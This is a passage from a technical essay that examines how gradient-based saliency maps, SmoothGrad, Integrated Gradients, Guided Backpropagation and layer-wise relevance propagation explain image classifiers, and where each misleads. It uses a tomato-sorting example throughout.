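(3, 1) is the correct explanation when the engineer wants to find the pixel that would affect the score most if its value rose by one unit, and (0, 5) is correct when the engineer wants to divide up the score that the picture actually received. The objection is therefore decisive only against people who read a gradient map as a division of the score, but most people read heat maps that way.

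Gradient times input gives a black pixel stored as zero a score of zero, because the pixel cannot be dimmed any further. This is why the black rot on the tomato stayed blank. Smilkov and colleagues add that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has none there, so some of the map's sharpness may come from the photograph. The method also still relies on a derivative, which measures the effect of dimming a pixel slightly. For a linear classifier, that effect can be scaled up to the effect of removing the pixel, but for a deep network this may fail badly.

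### Scores that are flat or jagged

A score can rise as evidence accumulates and then stop rising, which researchers call saturation. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure the rot in two patches of a tomato. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, far above the limit of 1, so a tiny change in either patch has no effect. The gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. Yet the score would fall from 1 to 0 if both patches were sound. Covering one patch at a time would not reveal this either, because the other patch is enough to keep the score at 1.

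Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this function to show that gradients violate a condition they call sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. They report that this failure leads gradient maps of real photographs to highlight irrelevant features.

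Where the score is not flat, its slope may be erratic. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with random weights and 200 ReLU units in each layer. Each network took a single number as input and produced a single number as output. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in a network with one hidden layer, but in a network with 24 layers the slopes resembled white noise, so the slope at one input was almost no guide to the slope at the next.

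The correlation between the slopes at two inputs depends on how many active routes through the network the inputs share. A route from input to output contributes to the slope only if every ReLU unit along it is active. For two typical inputs, half of the units in a layer are active for each and a quarter are active for both, so only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. After *L* layers, the inputs share $1/2^L$ of their active routes, and the correlation between their slopes falls to the same figure, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers. The correlation falls much less in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With standard normalisation, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

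Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, and their proofs apply to networks before training. They expect the effect to weaken during training, so these figures are weak evidence about a trained classifier. But Smilkov and colleagues found large fluctuations in a trained network. They added faint noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes changed considerably, even though the final picture looked the same as the original and the network classified the picture correctly throughout. They tested only one pixel of one photograph, so the result doesn't show how common such fluctuations are in trained networks.

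### Logits or probabilities

A gradient map also depends on which output the engineer differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function *g* to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^{g}$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

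The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of *g*. Suppose the tomato sorter has the logit 3*a* for "spoiled" and 0 for "sound", where *a* measures the rot in one patch and *b* is the brightness of an empty corner. The gradient of the "spoiled" logit is 3 for the patch and 0 for the corner. Adding 10*b* to both logits changes these values to 3 and 10. The corner now dominates the map, although every photograph still gets the same probabilities.

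An engineer can avoid this by differentiating the logarithm of the probability instead:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The gradient of any *g* cancels because it is added in the first term and subtracted in the second, where the probabilities add up to one. But if the classifier is almost certain of class *c*, the two terms themselves nearly cancel, leaving slopes close to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random irregularities left over from training can easily obscure these slopes. Similarly, a ripple in the function with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change a slope by 10.

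Researchers have not settled on whether to use logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for caution with logits, giving the example of two training runs that produce the same probabilities around a picture but very different logit maps. Yet *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient methods varied considerably with the choice of output, and that logits gave better localisation. Simonyan and colleagues' reason for using logits also still holds, since a change in probability may come entirely from a rival class.

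Logit gradients often resemble the object, which is odd if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to how common the picture *x* is within class *c*, the logit gradient shows how to make the picture more typical of that class. They trained several versions of a network, some meant to bring this implicit model closer to real photographs and one meant to push it further away. Then they replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy held up best for the networks trained for a closer match and worst for the one trained for a poorer match.

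Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's maps to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. Maps from the closer-matched networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. Another network's maps should not explain a network better than its own do, so the result suggests that these maps reflect what pictures of a class look like at least as much as how a particular network decides. However, the idea of an implicit model only partly explains ordinary networks. The ordinary network's implicit model scored noisy pictures as more typical than real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why normal training should produce any match at all. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients.

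### Places where the evidence might have been

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs, so Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they did know (*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*). Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

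Networks trained on these pictures were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers. But their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The researchers suspected that the maps were marking places where the digit appeared in *other* pictures, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on pictures with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps for these networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern.

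The effect is exact in a smaller example, where each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine numbers are zero. A trained network with one hidden layer classified every test input correctly, but its gradient had the same size at all five positions where the signal could occur and was zero at the other five. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network of this kind can have this gradient even when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

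The network was flexible enough to have a different gradient for each input, but training gave it the same pattern of slopes everywhere, like Fong and Vedaldi's linear classifier. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the map in the ten-number example, because the empty positions are zero. It might not fix the map in BlockMNIST, where the other block contains a drawn pattern.

Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary image datasets. They kept only the pixels with the largest slopes, blacked out the rest and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the pixels with the smallest slopes, and compared the two networks' accuracy:

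| Dataset | Result for ordinary networks |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Pixels with large slopes gave higher accuracy |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Mostly no better than a random choice of pixels |
| CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet | Pixels with *small* slopes gave higher accuracy when less than 40% of the picture remained |

The last row is surprising, but it is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST, where the original network itself was tested on pictures with part blanked out. Training a new network on partly blackened pictures shows how much information the remaining pixels contain, not whether the original network used it. The pattern of blackened pixels might also reveal the class.

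Networks trained to resist adversarial examples did far better. Their gradient maps highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST, and the pixels with large gradients were the more informative ones in all four ordinary datasets. This helps an engineer who can still choose how to train a classifier, but it does not help explain an ordinary network already in use, because a robust network is a different classifier.

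The gradient is still a correct derivative. Drawing a stroke over the square pattern might well change the score, in which case the gradient should be large there. But a user would be wrong to treat the highlighted pattern as part of the evidence. This problem is easy to miss because plain gradients tend to do well in simple randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation and several other methods with cleaner-looking maps fail.

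### Why small changes can alter the map

Two photographs that look identical and get the same answer can have very different gradient maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

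Random noise mostly disturbed the details of the maps and left their overall shape intact. Alterations of the same size that the researchers had designed to change the maps had a greater effect. In one photograph of a lorry, the highlighted area moved from the lorry to a cloud above it, while the label stayed the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a hardly visible alteration can even make a map resemble one chosen in advance. This worked with six explanation methods, and in one case the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". The classifications did not change, and the networks' outputs barely changed.

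The change in the gradient depends on the second derivatives of the score. For a small alteration δ,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where *H*, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so nobody can manipulate its gradient map. But that map is stable only because it is the same for every picture. A map that tells pictures apart has to change with the picture, and the trouble comes from how fast it changes. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that many tiny changes can add up, which makes large pictures more vulnerable. Their results for the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10 were indeed more stable.

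Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the pictures with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each picture is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can turn the perpendicular a long way without changing the score. In two dimensions the surface is just a line. On a circle with a radius of 10, moving 0.1 along the line turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, but on a circle with a radius of 0.1 it turns by 57 degrees. For a network with smooth activation functions, they prove that

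$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here *h* is the gradient scaled to length one, $d_g$ is the shortest distance between the two pictures along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood. Two pictures may also be close together in a straight line but far apart along the surface, so the map can change even more. With ReLU units, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature has no limit. The theorem gives only an upper bound on how far the map can change, and the actual change may be smaller.

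Ghorbani and colleagues insist that the gradient in these experiments correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both pictures, and that the fragility lies in the network. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it is much less useful to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy, who would have no way of knowing which of two very different maps to follow.

### Averaging over noisy copies

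If slopes vary sharply from one picture to the next, an average over nearby pictures should be steadier. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture *n* times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map and σ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 pictures by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They had no way to measure faithfulness, and acknowledge that the speckles in a plain gradient map might reflect how the network really decides. Their inspection therefore shows that SmoothGrad's maps are more plausible, but not whether they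 are faithful.

Averaging the slopes over noisy copies gives the slope of the average score. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a network with one layer. With a suitable kind of noise, SmoothGrad gives exactly the gradient of the same network with each ReLU replaced by softplus, a ReLU with its corner rounded off:

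$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A smaller β rounds the corner more and lowers the limit on the curvature. In deeper networks, the two methods produced similar maps, and softplus needed only one pass through the network instead of the usual 10 to 50. Both methods largely restored the original maps of manipulated pictures and made new manipulation harder. The maps are more stable, but they describe a smoothed network rather than the one that classifies the photographs.

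Smoothing does little about the other problems. In the saturation example, noise with a σ of 0.2 on each patch would bring the sum below 1 in only about one of 5,000 noisy copies, so the average slope stays practically zero. A linear classifier has the same slopes for every noisy copy, so it still gets the same map for every picture. Adding the same function to every logit still changes the map.

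The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. If a pixel is already white, half of the noisy copies will give it a value beyond white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values cause much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps, and puts their share at up to 12.6%. Even values within the range produce grainy pictures that the classifier may rarely receive in normal use.

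### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the picture *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens. In practice, a program adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points along the way.

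For min(1, $x_1 + x_2$) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each patch gets 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for practically every network.

However, completeness does not show which part of the path the credit comes from. In this example, all of it comes from the first half, before the score levels off. If a photograph's score levels off that early, the map depends entirely on how the network responds to versions less than half as bright as the original, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

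Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among features. For min($x_1, x_2$) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues say it "seems somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but they argue that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice because it is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and offer four new sets of conditions that do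 single out the method within a given class.

An engineer can't use such proofs to choose a baseline. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice matters with the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. From (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct for their baselines. In the second case, only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input.

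Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero attribution to every pixel that matches the baseline, so a black baseline would hide black rot on a tomato and a white one would hide white mould. An engineer could average the results over many baselines, such as other photographs from the farm, so that no single colour disappears. The map would then show how this tomato's score differs from that of a typical farm photograph, which is a reasonable but different question. The calculation would also take longer.

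The pixel values that represent black depend on how a program shifts its inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues that adds a constant to every input and changes the network's first layer to cancel it out, so the new network gives the same answers as the old one. In the linear example with weights (3, 1) and pixel values (0, 5), adding 1 to both values gives (1, 6), and a constant of −4 in the classifier brings the score back to 5. The gradient is still (3, 1), but gradient times input changes from (0, 5) to (3, 6), and so does Integrated Gradients if the baseline remains a list of zeros. If the engineer also shifts the baseline to (1, 1), so that it still represents a black picture, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 5) again. Many programs shift pixel values before classification. Simonyan and colleagues centred theirs on zero, so a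 list of zeros in their network represented the average training picture instead of a black one.

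## Why some backpropagation methods redraw the image

Gradient maps are often speckled and hard to read. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation make much cleaner maps by changing one step of the backward calculation, but these maps depend mostly on the photograph and hardly at all on the class the engineer asks about. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation have the same fault.

### Three rules for a ReLU

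Suppose that a ReLU unit received the number *y* on the forward pass, and that a signal *R* reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The three methods differ in the signal *T* that continues towards the pixels:

$$T_{\rm gradient} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad T_{\rm DeconvNet} = \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R \qquad T_{\rm guided} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

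| Input *y* | Signal *R* | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient is a true derivative. The other two methods discard negative signals at every layer. These signals come from units whose activity lowers the class score, so discarding them removes evidence against the class.

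Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit. Their network had max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest response in each small window. DeconvNet records where each of these responses was and puts the signal back in the same place. It then sets negative values to zero, because the responses it is meant to rebuild are never negative, and applies the layer's filters in reverse.

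Zeiler and Fergus noted that the result resembles a small piece of the original image. Simonyan and colleagues described the aim as approximately reconstructing each layer's input. Zeiler and Fergus used these reconstructions to find faults in the first two layers of a well-known classifier, then improved its accuracy by using smaller filters and moving them in shorter steps. The reconstructions become misleading when someone reads them as the reason for a classification.

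Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built a network without max-pooling, and DeconvNet no longer produced recognisable pictures for its higher layers. Adding the plain gradient's condition, *y* > 0, to DeconvNet made the pictures sharp again.

### How random filters return the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compared the three methods on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. To find out why, they studied an untrained network.

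The network has three layers: the picture, a convolutional layer with *N* filters and ReLU units, and a last layer that computes the logits. All its weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. Each filter $w_i$ looks at one small patch $y_j$ of the picture at a time, and its unit fires if the product $w_i^T y_j$ is positive. The weight from that unit to the logit of class *k* is $V_{ij,k}$. For each patch, Guided Backpropagation computes

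$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ij,k},0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^T y_j > 0]$$

To make the map, the method adds up these results over all patches, each at its patch's position, and scales the total for display. The map is therefore a sum of copies of the filters that fired, all with positive weights.

A made-up example with a two-pixel patch shows why this sum looks like the patch. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and there are eight filters, each a vector of length 1, pointing in evenly spaced directions. The three that fire are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Their sum is (2.4, 0), which points the same way as the patch because the second components cancel.

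Now suppose the weights from these three units to the logit are 1, 1 and −1. Guided Backpropagation drops the third filter and gets (1.7, 0.7), about 22 degrees away from the patch, while the plain gradient subtracts it and gets (1, 1.4), about 55 degrees away. With many more filters, the sideways parts cancel almost completely in Guided Backpropagation. The plain gradient subtracts about as many filters as it adds, so the patch cancels and random noise remains.

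The general result depends on the average contribution of a random filter, counting those that did not fire as zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^T y_j>0]\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

Here *c* is the standard deviation of the weights. The average has exactly the same direction as the patch. The class affects the sum only through the positive parts of the weights $V_{ij,k}$, which have the same average for every class. With enough filters, Guided Backpropagation therefore approximately reproduces the input image, whatever class the engineer chooses.

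The recovery is not quite perfect, because dividing by $\|y_j\|$ gives every patch the same strength, so faint parts of the picture come out too strong. Nie and colleagues assume in the proof that all patches have equal length, and they ignore the picture's borders.

DeconvNet produces noise in this network. It keeps only positive signals, but it includes filters that did not fire, and the full set of random filters averages to zero.

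### Small filters and max-pooling

Recovering a patch of *p* numbers with an error of ε takes on the order of *p*/ε² filters, ignoring some smaller factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has *p* = 27, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes the whole picture as input, so *p* is about 150,000 for a typical photograph.

Nie and colleagues confirmed the difference. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, the Guided Backpropagation map was recognisable, but in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units it was noise. Even with smaller pictures and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a less recognisable map than a convolutional one with 64 filters. The crispness of these maps therefore depends heavily on the architecture, and anyone who takes it as a sign of a good explanation is being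 misled by an artefact of the method.

Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave in much the same way. The largest response in a window usually belongs to a unit that fired, so returning the signal to that unit has nearly the same effect as the condition *y* > 0. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. This also fits Springenberg and colleagues' experience with a network that had no max-pooling. The match is imperfect because some units that fired are not the largest in their window, and in some windows no unit fires. This may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

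Making the random network deeper changes little, because the signal that reaches the first convolutional layer still behaves roughly like random numbers with a mean of zero, so the same averaging applies. In VGG-16 with random weights, both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation reproduced fine details of the photograph.

### What training changes

Trained filters point in some directions more than others. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches. In trained networks, the background therefore fades while the outline of the object remains, which Nie and colleagues call *partial* image recovery.

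They also explain why the map of a trained network barely depends on the class. In VGG-16, the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of the first fully connected layer had very similar histograms. They infer that the signal from any unit in that layer would produce nearly the same picture, so choosing another class would only change the proportions in which these pictures are mixed. Two sets of weights can have the same histogram but be arranged quite differently, so this argument is much weaker than the theorem, and the case for trained networks rests mainly on experiments.

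In the largest of these, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and picked two random classes for each. They drew a map for each class and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or Guided Backpropagation, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. A map has to change with the class to explain a choice between classes, but that change is not enough, because the random network's gradient map is noise and still differs greatly between classes.

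They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. The change in the gradient map is weak evidence that it tracks the decision, since tiny alterations can rearrange a gradient map even when the label stays the same. The lack of change in the other two maps is stronger evidence that they don't explain the decision, because a map that looks the same for "panda" and "busby" can't show why the network switched from one to the other.

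An engineer can do a similar check on the tomato sorter in about a minute by generating maps for "spoiled" and "sound" from the same photograph. If both maps show the same outline of a tomato, neither shows how the classifier tells spoiled tomatoes from sound ones.

### Edges in a plain gradient

Even an unmodified gradient can trace the outlines in a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show this for a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The slope of the score at a pixel is

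$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where *w* holds the filter's weights and *a* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. The slope depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active, so it can take at most 512 different values. In an even area, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, which gives every pixel there the same slope. Near an edge the pattern of active units can change, and the slope changes with it.

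A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose that each unit multiplies the pixel to its left by −2, its own pixel by 1 and the pixel to its right by 2, and that the row continues unchanged at both ends:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Unit's sum before the ReLU** | 8 | 8 | 8 | −4 | −10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Slope of the score** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

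The bright and dark areas get the same slope, and only the boundary stands out. This filter misses edges in the other direction, because all its units stay active when the row goes from dark to bright. A network with many filters would pick up both kinds of edges.

The result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the gradient of a random network is noise, because the two networks have different last layers. Nie and colleagues' network has random output weights of both signs, whereas this one adds up all its units with a weight of 1. Every backward signal is therefore positive, so the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation give identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle holds for stacked convolutional layers.

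They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that has no access to the classifier. The pictures looked very similar, and the edges often fell on features that a person would expect the classifier to use. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily mistake the outline for an explanation. However, Guided Backpropagation in a trained network does slightly more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues compared it with a detector of vertical edges and found that it also removed some of the background.

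### Relevance propagation and matrices of rank one

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score itself, passing it back from the output one layer at a time and giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what biases and small stabilising terms absorb. Researchers still use LRP, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends it for checking which variables a network relies on, but says users should justify the rule they choose for each layer.

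The basic version, the *z*-rule, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the response of unit *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to unit *j* in the next layer, and *R* is relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 6, 2 and −2:

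| Rule | Relevance passed to the three inputs |
|---|---|
| *z* | 6, 2, −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 9, 3, −6 |

The choice of rule matters because of what happens over many layers. Under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that a long product of such matrices normally approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column:

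$$C = c\,\gamma^T, \qquad Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

For any signal *v* from the later layers, the result is the same pattern *c* multiplied by a number. Programs rescale a map before displaying it, so the number has no visible effect unless it is negative, which reverses the colours. The later layers, which determine the class, therefore don't affect which pixels stand out.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. One signal starts entirely in the left unit and another entirely in the right unit. After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which are nearly identical. At each layer, the two new signals are weighted averages of the previous two, and because no weight is negative, they can't lie outside the range between those two.

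The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers satisfy these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly, because each unit exchanges relevance only with its neighbours, and 1×1 filters do not mix relevance between positions.

Sixt and colleagues therefore measured how far real networks converge. For 200 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the relevance at the final layer with random numbers, passed it back, and compared the patterns that came from different random starts. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two patterns point in exactly the same direction. Most of the methods they tested reached at least 0.99. The results for LRP depended on the rule:

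| LRP rule | Convergence |
|---|---|
| *z* | None; in networks with only ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, the rule equals gradient times input |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Strong, as the theorem predicts |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Strong, although the matrices contain negative entries |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker in VGG-16, still considerable in the residual network ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| *z* in the last, fully connected layers and αβ in the convolutional layers | Only in the convolutional layers of VGG-16; throughout ResNet-50 |

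In the mixed version for VGG-16, the last layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but not change the details inside them. The *z*-rule avoids convergence, but it has the same faults as gradient times input, including the blank patch over black rot.

With α = 1 and β = 0, Sixt and colleagues made two maps of VGG-16's response to the same picture, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel", and the maps were practically identical. Subtracting one class's map from another's, as some researchers have proposed, brings out the small remaining difference but doesn't stop the convergence. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's response with its response to a reference input, did not converge. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, it converged too.

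They suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because the usual test photographs contain only one object. If a picture contains only a cat, a map of the cat looks right for any class. They also accept that the fault may be harmless in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the prediction may need only low-level features.

The problem persists in newer architectures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 to a vision transformer, a network that exchanges information between image patches through attention. The maps kept much of their structure even after all the weights were randomized. The same rules did well on other measures, though. Two LRP variants designed for or adapted to such networks performed best when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the drop in the class score. A map can therefore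 mark pixels that matter to the network but give little indication of which class they support.

### One explanation for both

The rank-one argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative signals to zero on the way back means the calculation is no longer a fixed chain of matrices. For that case, Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues, whose theorem does not cover LRP. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) found it odd that such similar maps should need two separate explanations, and offered one for both in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

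They measure alignment, the cosine similarity between a map and the input picture. Their idea is that these methods all drop terms that would turn the signal away from the network's own responses. For one layer of a ReLU network without biases, the plain backward step satisfies

$$\langle A_{l-1},\; W_l M_l r_l\rangle = \sum_j A_{l,j}\, r_{l,j}$$

The left side measures how well the new signal agrees with the responses $A_{l-1}$ of the layer below. On the right, $A_{l,j}$ is the response of unit *j* and $r_{l,j}$ is the signal that reaches it. $W_l$ holds the weights, and $M_l$ blocks inactive units. Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so dropping the negative signals, as Guided Backpropagation does, can only increase the sum. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 drops negative weights instead, which also increases the agreement. Zheng and colleagues call such methods negative filtering rules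 and include RectGrad, which keeps only the strongest contributions.

For a random network with one hidden layer, they prove that every negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. The weights need not be Gaussian, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction. They also prove that, if the weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, a signal aligned with one layer's responses leads to better alignment in the layer below than a random signal does. Alignment can then build up from layer to layer until the signal reaches the picture. Random weights nearly meet these conditions, and do so more closely than trained weights. In their tests on VGG-16, alignment grew with the number of layers that used a filtering rule, and was clearly weaker in the trained network than in the random one.

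Two further experiments were meant to decide between the theories. In one, random weights spread evenly over all directions aligned the maps as well as Gaussian weights did, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did worse. Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence against Nie and colleagues, but the earlier theorem covers only Gaussian weights, so the experiment extends that result without contradicting it.

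In the other experiment, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, keeping for instance only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. Much of the picture disappeared from the maps, although random weights in the same layers had left it largely intact. They argue that if later layers had no influence, as the rank-one account implies, deleting weights should have made no difference either. The result shows that later layers can affect the map, but it is weaker evidence against the theorem itself, because deleting so many weights can produce the zero columns and right angles that the theorem excludes. For LRP, both accounts may well be correct.

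Nie and colleagues regard Guided Backpropagation as unrelated in principle to the network's decisions, but Zheng and colleagues think its maps show which information from the picture the network uses, though not how much each pixel counts for a class. Zheng and colleagues fed the maps back into a small classifier in place of the photographs. When the evidence for the chosen class stayed similar, the classifier's original answer was more likely to be correct.

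A good line drawing of the object might pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence that the maps explain a decision. The more modest reading is better supported. If a map shows a tomato's stalk and outline but not its rot, the engineer has reason to suspect that the network lost information about the rot at an early layer, and can test this by altering the photograph. But if the rot does appear, the map doesn't show whether it counted towards "spoiled", "sound" or neither.

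## Deletion masks and the network artefacts they find

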